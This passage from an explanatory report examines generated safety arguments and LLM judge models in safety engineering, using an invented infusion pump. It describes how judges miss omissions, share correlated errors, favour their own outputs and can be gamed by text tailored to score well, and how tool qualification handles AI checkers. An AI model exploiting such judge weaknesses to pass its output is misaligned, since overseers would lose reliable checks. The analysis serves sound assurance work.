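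The department said the output showed "quality, rigor, and depth". According to a department spokesperson cited in Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the expert who checked the document considered it consistent with a "Revision 0", meaning a first issue that people expect to revise. The spokesperson blamed gaps in the text on the source documents, which were preliminary, and counted the tool's ability to find missing or inconsistent information as an advantage.

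The tool also had difficulty telling a parameter's safety limits from its operating ranges. An operating range is where the equipment normally runs, and a safety limit is the value it must not pass. If the invented pump normally stops in 0.2 to 0.3 seconds and must always stop within 0.5 seconds, the design file contains both sets of figures. An argument that gives the operating range as the limit misstates what makes the pump safe, but checking that each number appears in a source would not catch the error.

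The demonstration is good evidence that a model can restructure a long document quickly. It is much weaker evidence that a model can write a safety argument, because experts had already written the source analyses and the instructions for each step the tool performed.

### Where generated arguments help

The time savings matter because safety cases are long. One for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents, and much of the work is arranging material that engineers already understand. Chen, Deng and Du combined language models with formal methods in a tool called Trusta and found that the safety cases it generated helped people create and improve their own. The developers evaluated the tool themselves, using models as old as ChatGPT-3.5.

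A more cautious approach limits automation to known patterns. *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025) describes a research tool that assembles an argument from a top-level claim, a description of the system and a set of "theories", or reusable rules for breaking one kind of claim down into others. Reviewers can then concentrate on whether each theory is valid and applies to this system.

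The best results concern defeaters. Viger and his colleagues at the University of Toronto built a method in which a model proposes defeaters and engineers decide which to take up. Three reviewers assessed 171 generated defeaters, and eight practitioners used the method on safety cases. The practitioners added about 32% of the generated defeaters to their cases. About half gave concrete information on what the doubt was, where it applied and why it mattered, and only about 5% were beyond repair (for example, incoherent). Only the model found about 30% of the defeaters, and only people found about 23%.

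Viger's main argument for this use is that its errors are safer. A false defeater creates false doubt, which takes up some of an engineer's time, whereas a false argument creates false confidence. He seems right about any single defeater, but a long list can still create false confidence if the engineers treat it as complete. Graydon and Lehman also ask whether a model does better than a printed checklist of common defeaters, and comparing the model with unaided engineers cannot show this.

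Bloomfield's own trial shows why completeness is hard to judge. He had ChatGPT and Gemini Pro list defeaters for a published safety project, then estimated the total number with a method biologists use to count fish. If two models find *n*₁ and *n*₂ defeaters and *m* of them are the same, the estimated total is *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*. Two lists of 20 with 10 in common would suggest 40 defeaters, of which the models had found 30. Bloomfield's overall list of about 40 gave an estimate of roughly 70. He calls the figure speculative because the method assumes independent searches and the models learned from similar text. If models tend to miss the same defeaters, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Both models missed the defeater he judged most important, although they found its general class.

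Consistency checking is promising but less developed. Viger's group had a model identify which parts of a safety case a change would affect. Early results were good for tightly constrained changes, such as replacing one standard pattern with another, but Viger lists omitting a critical item among the risks. Bloomfield tested a step that many automatic checks need: translating claims from English into a simple logical form. He had Gemini Pro translate 285 real safety claims and then turn them back into English. The meaning changed or was partly lost in 36 of them, about 13%. The losses were often qualifiers, such as the clause "necessary to support safe operations" in one claim.

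Losing a qualifier in translation can hide a defeater. G3 is the claim that the pump stops within 0.5 seconds of *detecting* a bubble. Without "detecting", the claim appears to cover every bubble, and a consistency check would find nothing wrong with the argument for G2. Translating the claim back would reveal the loss here, but Bloomfield warns that this method can also confirm a mistake made in the first translation.

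### Bloomfield on the value of struggling

Bloomfield distinguishes between people who produce good safety cases because of the struggle and people who do so despite it. The first group comes to understand the system by working out the argument, while the second spends its effort on unwieldy documents and formatting. Automating that paperwork saves time and is a clear benefit, but if a tool works out the argument instead, part of the safety work is lost, even if the resulting document is identical.

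In the pump example, an engineer who has to write down why G3 and G4 are enough for G2 must ask how air could still reach the patient, and may think of the bubbles that the detector misses. Receiving a finished paragraph removes the need to ask. The two kinds of effort are hard to separate in advance because, as Bloomfield notes, editorial problems can lead to "Eureka moments" and a claim that is hard to formalise may be one that needs attention. He also reports from his own experiments that generating defeaters was "somewhat addictive" and could displace thinking.

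This is an experienced assessor's hypothesis, not a measured effect, and its weakness is that human effort does not guarantee understanding. Bloomfield recognises a third group, people who struggle and still produce bad safety cases, and people also wrote the paperwork that worried safety engineers after the Nimrod accident. But a company that replaces the effort needs some other way to gain the understanding, and a better-looking document cannot provide it. Bloomfield does not oppose automation, but he wants researchers to measure its effect on understanding separately from its effect on efficiency, and he thinks a model that raises doubts could serve as a colleague. Alexander's objection to generated hazard analyses also rests on what engineers learn by producing them.

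### What must stand outside the text

Engineers can safely use a generated argument to organise material, for example by arranging G1 to G4 in the format a regulator expects. They can also use it to point to evidence, provided that every factual sentence cites the version and page of a record, and that someone compares the numbers with that record and checks what they mean there. Finally, they can use it to challenge the case with proposed defeaters. Viger's practitioners found generated defeaters especially useful as a sanity check after a first pass. Working in that order also protects the engineers' own thinking, because they write down their doubts before they see the model's output.

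The evidence must exist independently of the generated argument, as must the hazard analysis that determines what the argument should cover. Someone who has examined the system must also have judged the evidence sufficient. If that person then adopts a generated paragraph, their judgement can count as expert opinion, and it matters little who drafted the wording. A reviewer who only found the paragraph convincing has not formed an independent opinion.

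One practical check is to delete the generated prose and see what still supports each claim. In the invented pump example, the measured stop times still support G3 and the clinical analysis still supports G4. But only a generated paragraph linked these two claims to G2, by asserting that together they were enough to support it. An engineer now has to establish whether they are, starting with the smallest bubble the detector can sense.

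## What a judge model's score can and cannot show

The fictional manufacturer soon has more generated text than its engineers can read closely, so a judge model scores everything first. It has already given 0.94 out of 1 to the draft of SR-112 that says "5 seconds". To decide how much to trust that score, an engineer has to know how the company set up the judge and how often the judge misses real defects.

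### How a judge score is made

A judge model's score depends on the rubric, the prompt and the model. The rubric lists the criteria and describes each grade. The prompt contains the rubric, the item and any documents to check it against, and sets the answer format. The model matters because different models grade the same item differently. A threshold then turns the score into an action, such as sending every item below 0.8 to an engineer.

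The rubric used for the 0.94 score had no criterion for the stop time, and the prompt did not include the clinical analysis, so even a perfect judge model could not have determined that the limit should be half a second. If the company adds the analysis to the prompt and a criterion that the limit must match it, the same model may score the same draft close to zero, but neither score is the probability that SR-112 is correct.

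Some judges return probabilities, but these can be very inaccurate. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested eight typed decision models, which give a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. On general user questions, one model gave its verdicts an average probability of 90%, but only 67% of them were correct.

A few words in the prompt can also change a judge's results a great deal. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), judge models compared AI-drafted clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations. One judge, told only to check that the transcript supported everything in the note, flagged 9.6% of the notes that lacked a fact. When also told to check whether anything important was missing, the same model flagged 40.3%. Its false alarms on perfect notes also rose,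 from 8.9% to 31.8%, so most of the increase came from a greater tendency to flag any note.

A judge model's score is informative only alongside two rates measured for the same task, model and prompt. The miss rate is the share of known defects that the judge passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good items that it flags.

### The defects that pass

Suppose the invented manufacturer generates 10,000 requirements, test steps and procedures, and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. The judge flags 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. The table compares this judge with one that flags only 50% of the wrong ones because it is prone to some of the same errors as the model that wrote the text.

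| Invented example: 10,000 outputs, 200 of them wrong | Judge catches 90% | Judge catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged | 180 | 100 |
| Good outputs flagged | 490 | 490 |
| Total flagged | 670 | 590 |
| Wrong outputs that pass | 20 | 100 |
| Share of passed outputs that are wrong | 0.2% | 1.1% |

The better judge helps an engineer find defects. About one in four of the 670 outputs it flags is defective, compared with one in 50 outputs picked at random. But the judge also passes 20 wrong outputs, and their scores don't distinguish them from the other 9,310 it passes.

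When the catch rate falls to 50%, five times as many defects pass, but the number of flags falls only from 670 to 590. An engineer could easily mistake that for a better batch of drafts. To detect the drop in the catch rate, the company needs outputs whose defects it already knows, because it cannot detect the drop by counting flags or watching the average score.

Overall accuracy is just as unhelpful here. A judge that passes every output catches no faulty ones but is right 98% of the time, while the better judge gives the right verdict on 9,490 outputs, or 94.9%.

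The number of known defects in a test determines how low a miss rate the test can demonstrate. If the judge's true miss rate is *p*, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent defects is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 1% and 300 defects, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If a judge catches all 300, engineers can therefore state with 95% confidence that it misses no more than about 1% of defects. A single miss among the 300 raises that bound to about 1.6%. When there are no misses, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of defects, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 defects.

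The calculation assumes that the known defects resemble those in the outputs the judge will review. Three hundred requirements with altered numbers are a fair test of whether the judge can detect errors like the one in SR-112, but they don't test whether it can detect missing hazards. The defects should also be new to the judge, and nobody should have used them to tune the prompt.

Such a set is hard to build. Fox and colleagues first considered using clinicians' notes as the answer key, but all 98 audited notes differed materially from their transcripts. They then tried to create notes with one fact removed entirely. A panel of models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts and rejected most of the others because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Safety documents also repeat information, so a manufacturer that deletes a hazard from one table may leave it elsewhere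 in the document.

### Model reviews of safety arguments

The most direct test of judge models on safety arguments is *LLMs as Judges*, in which Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four published, human-written cases, including a safety case for a generic patient-controlled pain-relief pump and a security case for messaging software. The prompts covered the four review steps in the GSN standard, from following the argument to trying to defeat it. The study did not measure a miss rate.

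The researchers wrote each prompt in three ways: with the task alone, with step-by-step instructions, and with those instructions plus a worked example. They ran every combination five times, which produced 960 reviews. Each review included a score from 1, for a perfect case, to 5, for a totally flawed one.

The models agreed little on individual scores, although their mean scores, between 2.5 and 3.75, seemed to agree. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 is complete agreement and 0 is about what chance would produce. Kappa ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 across the 12 combinations of review step and prompt style, and was negative in nine of them. If a manufacturer had used one of these scores as a release threshold, the result would have depended as much on its choice of model as on its safety case.

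One of the researchers then rated every review for informativeness, coherence and usefulness, again with 1 as the best mark. A colleague helped set the rating rules after both had rated a sample. DeepSeek-R1 with the worked example did best overall, averaging 1.95, and GPT-4.1 followed at 2.19. The detailed prompts made the reviews much more informative but improved their usefulness less. When the models tried to defeat the argument, reviews from the detailed prompts averaged between 1.1 and 1.7 for informativeness but between 2.7 and 3.55 for usefulness, so a clearly explained objection can still be of little help to an engineer.

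Some of the models' findings were good. For example, DeepSeek-R1 reported that the pain-relief pump's case gave no evidence for its claim to mitigate overinfusion. Gemini found the same gap but also wrongly reported that a second goal, underinfusion, lacked evidence, apparently because both goals were labelled G3. All four models sometimes invented details and missed elements that still needed support, and none consistently found every duplicate label. They also criticised the cases for relying on outside documents that the models had not been given.

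Yu and colleagues conclude that the models can help reviewers but cannot replace them. The evidence only loosely supports the claim that they can help, because there was no answer key and most of the results depend on one person's ratings. The models are also old now. The researchers knew in advance about the duplicate labels and some unsupported goals, so they could have run part of a better test by reporting how many of those each model found. A conventional program can find every duplicate label, so a manufacturer should not use a language model for that check.

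### Judges and writing style

The length, tone and order of answers can influence a judge model's verdict even when their content stays the same. Lukassen and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on seven language-model judges, two from 2024 and five from 2026. Each judge compared a better answer with a worse one. The researchers then changed something that should not matter, such as the order of the answers, and counted how many more verdicts changed than would change if the question were only repeated.

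The 2026 judges show almost no position bias, which is a preference for an answer because of where it appears. Swapping the answers changed at most 6 in 100 of their verdicts beyond chance, compared with 37 and 21 for the two older judges. But all five 2026 judges switched away from a better answer too often when the researchers padded it with extra words, and emotional wording still influenced them. On questions with definite answers, the various changes lowered the 2026 judges' average accuracy from 94–98% to 77–84%.

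Some of that drop may reflect reasonable judgment. The emotional rewrites may have made answers less clear, and the added citations were fake, so any judge that penalized them had good reason. The tests also compared pairs of answers, whereas the pump's judge scores one requirement at a time. Still, two drafts of SR-112 with the same limit should get the same verdict, and a manufacturer can check this with little work by rewording some of its known defects and comparing the verdicts.

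A judge may also tend to favour its own outputs over those of other models, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines as *self-preference*. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews earlier research that found similar preferences for models from the judge's own family and for models that merely behave like it. Replacing the judge with another model from the same supplier may therefore not remove the preference. Anyone who knows what a judge scores highly can also tailor text to get a higher score.

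### Omissions

Judge models are much better at finding a wrong statement than a missing one. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each a sound note and a copy with one planted defect, and used 495 pairs in the main evaluation. The defect was an added or altered fact in 202 of those pairs and a missing fact in the other 293. The researchers tested eight judge designs and counted how often each gave the flawed copy the lower score, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing.

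When the eight judge designs could compare a flawed note with a sound copy, they were right 79% to 94% of the time for added or altered facts and 50% to 63% of the time for omissions. Judges in real use never see the sound copy, and the results were worse without it. The best of the designs that gave a numerical score flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the perfect ones, hardly better than chance. Neither rewording the question nor asking it eight times instead of once fixed the problem.

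The judge detected more omissions when it had specific facts to check. In these methods, a model first lists the facts in the transcript and then checks whether each one appears in the note. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, and another caught 36.9% at 6.2%. Both still missed most of the notes with omissions. They failed when the deleted fact was still mentioned elsewhere in the note. The equivalent in a safety case would be a hazard that appears in the introduction but not in the argument.

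The main tests used one family of models with extended reasoning switched off. A judge from a second family caught more omissions, but the gap between detecting wrong facts and detecting missing ones appeared in both families. Fox's company, Composo, has its own judge product, although it also did poorly on omissions here.

In the invented pump example, a judge that has the clinical analysis can check one of the two errors by comparing "5 seconds" with half a second. It has no text to examine for the other error, the missing goal about bubbles that the detector fails to sense. Listing the facts from the source documents first would help only if one of those documents mentions the detector's limits. If the hazard analysis also omits them, the list can include every fact in the sources and still not reveal the missing goal.

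### When two evaluators agree

A common safeguard is to have several models assess the same case and call in a person when the models disagree. Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, examine this idea for assessing patients before surgery. They built a simple working system with advice from an anaesthetist. They ask what evidence would show that such a system is safe, and give no error rates because those would depend on the models used.

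Their example is bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug that can leave the lungs sensitive to oxygen indefinitely. Anaesthetists routinely give extra oxygen, which can cause severe lung scarring in someone who has had bleomycin. Many of the reported cases were fatal. Hospitals used to put a warning sticker on the front of the paper notes. In an electronic record the warning is often one flag among many, so a model or a person could easily miss it.

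In the York system, one model plays the anaesthetist and writes a summary of the patient's risks. Others play specialists, such as a cardiologist or a lung physician, and write their own. A judge model then compares the anaesthetist's summary with each specialist's and scores the match out of 100, using five weighted measures:

- **Coverage (30%)** is the share of the specialist's risks that also appear in the anaesthetist's summary.
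- **Critical items (30%)** checks predefined safety rules, such as delaying surgery when potassium is too high. One major miss limits this part to 0.4 out of 1, and several limit it to 0.2.
- **Correctness and specificity (20%)** penalises contradictions and vague statements.
- **Prioritisation (10%)** compares the order of the main risks.
- **Actionability (10%)** compares the recommended monitoring, preparation and reasons for delay.

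A total of 90 or more counts as high agreement. A major miss also caps the total at 69 and sends the case to a person. Without this cap, a summary with one major miss and full marks on everything else would score 82, which counts as medium agreement.

Suppose that both the anaesthetist model and the lung specialist model overlook bleomycin. The judge finds that their lists match and can award 100. Neither model extracted the entry that would trigger a safety rule, so nobody is called. Clegg and colleagues acknowledge that an error both models miss goes undetected. The score measures how well the summaries agree, so a high score does not show that either one is complete.

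The judge's arithmetic is another weak point. When the researchers asked the model how it calculated coverage, it gave a simple formula, but the prompt it had written for the judge did not include that formula. The prompt also included an instruction to "penalise" inaccuracies, without specifying by how much. And one patient record may use several abbreviations for oxygen saturation, which the judge has to match before it can count anything. Clegg and colleagues want explicit formulas, traceable evidence and calculations done by ordinary software. These changes would make the score reproducible, but it could still be 100 when nobody has noticed the bleomycin.

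They add that the only way to check for omissions is to compare the output with the source by hand. Fox and colleagues have since automated part of that comparison, but their results are far from good enough to replace the human reviewer.

### Correlated errors and larger panels

The same problem limits the value of a second judge. If two judges each miss 10% of defects independently, 1% of defects (0.1 × 0.1) get past both. In the invented example, that is two of the 200 wrong outputs. If the judges miss exactly the same defects, the second catches nothing new and 20 get past.

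Between these extremes, the joint miss rate is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*), where *p* is each judge's miss rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. The errors of strong current models can be highly correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With that correlation, the pump's two judges would both miss about 6% of defects, or 12 of the 200. Choosing the better answer is a different task from finding a wrong requirement, so the 12 only illustrates how large the effect could be.

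Hossain and colleagues also estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the estimate is *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). The three strong models are worth about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from smaller, freely available models have a correlation of 0.21 and are worth about 3.5. The estimate describes how much independent information the votes contain and does not predict how often the majority is right.

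In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) similarly found that nine models from seven families were worth about two independent votes. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Some of the errors are open to dispute because the correct answer was the one most of 100 people chose, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed.

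Results are similar for legal questions, which have clearer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but nobody could tell which one without knowing the answer.

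Better models will not necessarily solve this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar errors, even when they had different developers and architectures. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. A judge model that would have made the same mistake as the model it grades marks that mistake as correct, and Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves for this reason. The 50% column in the pump example describes this kind of judge.

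Buying the judge from another company is a weak safeguard. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, strong models from different companies were about as correlated as models from the same company. Pairing a strong model with a small one lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A panel that mixed strong and small models had more independent information than a panel of the three strong models, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate (91.5% compared with 93.3%).

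A manufacturer screening for defects can send an output to an engineer whenever either of two judges flags it, rather than taking a majority vote. This catches more defects but produces more false alarms. If two independent judges each wrongly flag 5% of good outputs, false alarms would rise from 490 with one judge to about 955 with two. A different kind of check, such as an automatic comparison of stop times with the clinical analysis, is probably a better addition than a second judge because it shares few of a language model's blind spots.

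### The role judges can earn

The best argument for judges is that they can apply the same criteria to every output, at a scale people cannot match. The 2026 language-model judges in Lukassen and colleagues' tests took about 3 to 6 seconds per judgment and cost $0.31 to $7.28 per 1,000 judgments. At those prices, judging 10,000 outputs would cost about $3 to $73, or more if the prompt included a long clinical analysis. A person who spent five minutes on each output would need more than 800 hours. When the researchers sent the same questions again, the judges repeated 91% to 98% of their verdicts on general questions and at least 97% on questions with definite answers. Typed decision models cost even less, and six of the eight repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on the general questions.

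Human reviewers also miss many errors. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors and omissions. A judge that reliably catches 90% of wrong numbers would be an improvement on a tired engineer at the end of a long file. It can also repeat the whole check after every edit, and the company can remeasure the judge's miss rate at any time.

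Judge models are therefore useful as a screen before human review. They can sort outputs so that engineers read the most suspicious ones first, and they can report specific findings. A finding that SR-112 allows 5 seconds while the clinical analysis allows half a second is more useful than a score of 0.94, because an engineer can check it in a minute, whether or not the judge is reliable in general.

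A person should review requirements that control a serious hazard, such as SR-112, whatever their score. For the rest, the manufacturer can have engineers examine a random sample of the outputs that passed. In the invented example, a sample of 300 has about a 48% chance of including at least one wrong output if the judge catches 90% of defects, and about a 96% chance if it catches only 50%. If the engineers find no wrong outputs, that is good evidence that the judge's catch rate is not as low as 50%, provided that they would recognize any defects in the sample.

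If the judge then catches all 300 known wrong limits, that result is evidence that the screen misses no more than about 1% of errors of that kind. It is not evidence for G3, the claim about the pump's stop time, which still rests on the bench test. Someone with authority over the risk must decide whether the defects that probably remain are acceptable, because the score cannot settle that.

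## Classifying AI generators and checkers as engineering tools

A compiler can turn correct code into a faulty program, and a test tool can pass a program that is wrong. Safety standards therefore require engineers to assess whether a tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one and, if so, whether something else in the process would catch the error. This assessment also suits generative AI, because a model that drafts requirements can introduce errors and a judge model can miss them.

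### Tool confidence levels in ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics and software in road vehicles, turns these questions into ratings, which Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* summarises. Tool impact is TI1 if engineers can argue that a malfunction of the tool could not introduce a safety-related error or leave one undetected, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 if there is high confidence that the process will prevent or detect the malfunction and its erroneous output, TD2 if confidence is medium, and TD3 in all other cases. The two ratings together determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

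| | TD1: high confidence | TD2: medium confidence | TD3: all other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1: no possible impact** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2: possible impact** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A TCL1 tool needs no qualification. The company must qualify a TCL2 or TCL3 tool, which means using methods the standard prescribes to produce evidence that the tool is fit for its use.

A TCL1 rating may indicate little about how good a tool is. Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* explains that TCL1 means either that the tool has no impact on safety or that the user's existing processes are highly likely to detect its errors. A checker that flagged requirements at random could reach TCL1 if later checks were certain to find everything it missed.

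The same model can therefore get different ratings in different processes. ISO 26262 does not cover medical devices, but the invented pump illustrates this. The model that wrote "5 seconds" into SR-112 is rated TI2 because it can introduce an error. If the only later check is a bench test whose limit the tester copies from the draft, the model is rated TD3 and therefore TCL3. If an engineer compares every number with the clinical analysis, and a second engineer repeats the comparison before release, the company could argue for TD1 and therefore TCL1.

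*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different scheme, which rates uses of language models by their autonomy and by the impact of a wrong output. It rates requirement consistency checks and design review assistants as low risk, and automated requirement generation as medium risk. Autonomy reflects how far a person *can* correct the model. The ISO 26262 rating is harder to satisfy because it depends on how likely the process is to catch an error in practice.

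### Reliance without verification in aviation

DO-330 is the civil aviation guidance on qualifying software tools. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informational paper from the industry user group Forum for Aeronautical Software, summarises the DO-330 rule on which tools need qualification. A company must qualify a tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a process required by the aviation software standards if nobody verifies the tool's output. Most projects can leave their compiler unqualified because they test the software it produces.

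Under this rule, a generator needs no qualification if someone independently verifies the requirements or code it produced. But a checker produces only findings, and confirming them would not reveal the defects it missed. To exempt a checker from qualification, the verification must also confirm the activity the checker replaces, which in effect means doing the check again.

If the pump's engineers read every requirement that the judge model flags but only a sample of those it passes, then under the aviation rule they are relying on the judge, and the company would have to qualify it. The company would not have to do so if the engineers reviewed every requirement in full anyway.

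Tool qualification has five levels. The strictest, TQL-1, has 76 objectives. It applies, for example, to a generator that turns diagrams into the most critical flight software when nobody reviews the code against the diagrams. Most tools are TQL-5, which has 14 objectives and covers tools that can miss an error but cannot put one into the software. According to Rapita Systems, a checker rises to TQL-4 for the two most critical classes of software if its user relies on it to eliminate or reduce other processes.

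TQL-5 requires no records of how developers built the tool, so a language model's undisclosed training data need not disqualify it. Showing that the model works reliably is harder. In the presentation *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026), an engineer at the software company Wind River, argues that probabilistic results do not fit a qualification process that expects determinism, and asks whether anyone can estimate how many false positives and false negatives there will be. Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, goes further and calls DO-330 qualification "currently not feasible for LLMs". As the alternative, he offers a tool sold by his company, Astra Labs, that tracks AI-generated items and their review status.

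Charrier spoke in June 2026 at a London workshop held by ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems. ELISA summarises the working advice from his session as using AI with a human in the loop but claiming no certification credit for its output until the standards catch up. That may take some time, as ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) lists a draft standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, and an aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, planned for the end of 2026.

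In a paper for a September 2026 conference, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) applied the existing principle to AI tools. A tool may not need qualification if people "fully and independently" verify its outputs. If an organisation relies on an output in safety-related work without that verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

### NVIDIA's reviewer for DriveOS requirements

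*Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026), from the same London workshop, classifies an AI reviewer that NVIDIA is developing for the software requirements of DriveOS, its vehicle operating system. The tool, DCCC-SRS, checks the decomposition, correctness, completeness and consistency of requirements. It grades them but cannot edit them, and a person decides what to do about each finding.

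The main argument for the tool is the number of comparisons a review requires. Thousands of work products, such as requirements and tests, produce tens of millions of pairs to compare, and Di Miscio and Saracino estimate that manual review would take tens of thousands of engineering days. They want to introduce AI reviewers before AI generators because a reviewer cannot write its own errors into the requirements.

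They divided the tool's operation into eight phases and listed four main risks, R1 to R4.

| Phase | Type of processing | Listed risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start and configure the service | Deterministic | |
| 2. Receive and validate the request | Deterministic | |
| 3. Retrieve input from the knowledge base | Deterministic | R1: malformed input |
| 4. Prepare and load the text for search | Hybrid | |
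| 5. Combine the input data | Hybrid | |
| 6. Analyse it with specialised AI agents | Mostly language model | R3: false positives; R4: false negatives |
| 7. Save the results | Deterministic | |
| 8. Transfer them to the analytics database | Deterministic | R2: malformed output |

Conventional software tests can cover the deterministic phases. The harder risks are in phase 6. If the tool misses a real error (a false negative), engineers find the defect late, which causes rework and may affect safety. A false positive can also affect safety, even if the tool has no editing rights, because an engineer who misinterprets it may introduce an error. In the invented pump example, the tool might wrongly report that the corrected limit of 0.5 seconds conflicts with an old document, and an engineer might change the limit back to 5 seconds.

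The list has no separate risk for phases 4 and 5, although Di Miscio and Saracino call for a detailed error analysis of every phase. If either phase dropped the pump's clinical analysis, the model would have nothing to compare with "5 seconds", and the omission would appear as a false negative in phase 6.

Di Miscio and Saracino rate the tool TI2 because it can introduce or mask errors. They rate its error detection TD1, citing a combination of mitigation in the tool's design, detection of input and output errors, workflow guardrails and later development activities. The expected result is TCL1, so the tool would need no qualification. They add that the tool "must not be used as sole evidence of SRS [software requirements specification] adequacy" and that its findings may only support an argument that rests on human review.

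This restriction is necessary because a TCL1 rating that depends on TD1 is not evidence that the tool finds defects. As with generated prose, the record of the human review should be enough to support a claim that the requirements are adequate, without the tool's report of "no findings".

The classification is the developer's own, not an independent assessment. The presentation describes TCL1 as an expectation, names no outside assessor, and reports no measured false-positive or false-negative rates in its text.

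### Whether people still catch what the tool misses

For a TI2 tool, the tool confidence level (TCL) depends entirely on the detection rating. If the reviewer's rating changed from TD1 to TD2, it would be classified as TCL2 and NVIDIA would have to qualify it. The TD1 rating depends partly on people and later activities catching the reviewer's false negatives, and both may be less effective than they appear.

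Later activities add little confidence if their numbers come from the requirement itself, as when the tester copies "5 seconds" from the draft into the pump's bench test.

People may also check less carefully because the tool exists. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that tool qualification overlooks this effect. Current frameworks assess whether an output is correct and whether people can catch the error, but a plausible, incomplete list of hazards can discourage engineers from looking for what is missing, even if the tool has not malfunctioned in the usual sense. Di Miscio and Saracino list automation bias and complacency among the risks of a reviewer. They offer workflow guardrails as a defence but do not measure how well these work.

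A short calculation shows how much less thorough a person's checking can become before adding a tool stops improving defect detection. Suppose a person working alone catches a share *h* of defects. When a tool is added, it catches a share *t*, and the person then catches a share *h′* of those it missed. Together they catch *t* + (1 − *t*)*h′*, which is more than the person would catch alone only if *h′* is greater than (*h* − *t*) ÷ (1 − *t*).

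If a hypothetical reviewer catches 80% of defects alone, adding a tool that catches 50% breaks even if the reviewer still finds 60% of the rest. If the tool catches only 10% of some kind of defect, the reviewer must still find about 78% of the rest. Careful review therefore matters most where the tool is weakest, which for the judge models tested on clinical notes was omissions. Breaking even would not justify TD1 either. In the first case, the reviewer would also miss 40% of the defects the tool missed, and later checks would have to find nearly all of those to justify TD1.

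Siddique's model of an engineer who reviews AI output before doing any independent analysis has the same form. Siddique assumes that the AI finds 65% of safety issues and an engineer alone finds 85%, then reduces the engineer's contribution for four reasons: the AI's framing, attention spent on verifying its findings, doubt about issues it did not report, and a shorter schedule. Together they find only 68%. Siddique says these values are illustrative, not measured, so the result shows only that such a loss is possible. Siddique also makes an arithmetic error, saying the AI would have to find 74% of issues for this arrangement to match the engineer alone, when the published formula gives about 84%.

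### Measuring the effect on reviewers

Siddique calls for controlled studies that compare ways of combining engineers and AI, and that measure how the engineers divide their effort and what they discover independently. To study an AI tool that reviews requirements, researchers could plant known defects in realistic specifications and randomly assign engineers to three groups. One group would work without the tool, one would see the tool's findings first, and one would record its own findings before seeing the tool's.

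The most important result would be the share of the tool's missed defects that each group caught. The total number of defects found could rise even as that share fell. Each group would need about 80 independent attempts to find such defects for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall to 75% would take about 1,100 attempts per group. The study should also last for months, since engineers may check a new tool's work carefully at first and less carefully later.

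That would test only the human part of the TD1 rating. To test the later activities, the company could leave the defects that everyone missed in a separate copy of the project and count how many its normal tests and reviews found. High detection rates in both parts would support TD1 for the kinds of defect studied. TD1 would be too optimistic if engineers using the tool caught far fewer of the defects it missed than engineers working without it, and later checks did not make up the difference.

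### The reply that the tool only adds findings

NVIDIA's best reply is that the AI reviewer only adds findings to a human review that still takes place. If engineers review the same scope and take as much time as before, a defect that the tool misses leaves the company no worse off. Recording the engineers' findings before anyone opens the tool's would help keep the human review unchanged. Siddique's model, which again uses assumed values, also supports starting with the engineer's own analysis.

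But this reply limits the savings a company can claim. If the company cuts human review hours because the tool works well, it cannot also rate the tool TCL1 on the grounds that full human review remains. Correcting defects earlier could still save time.

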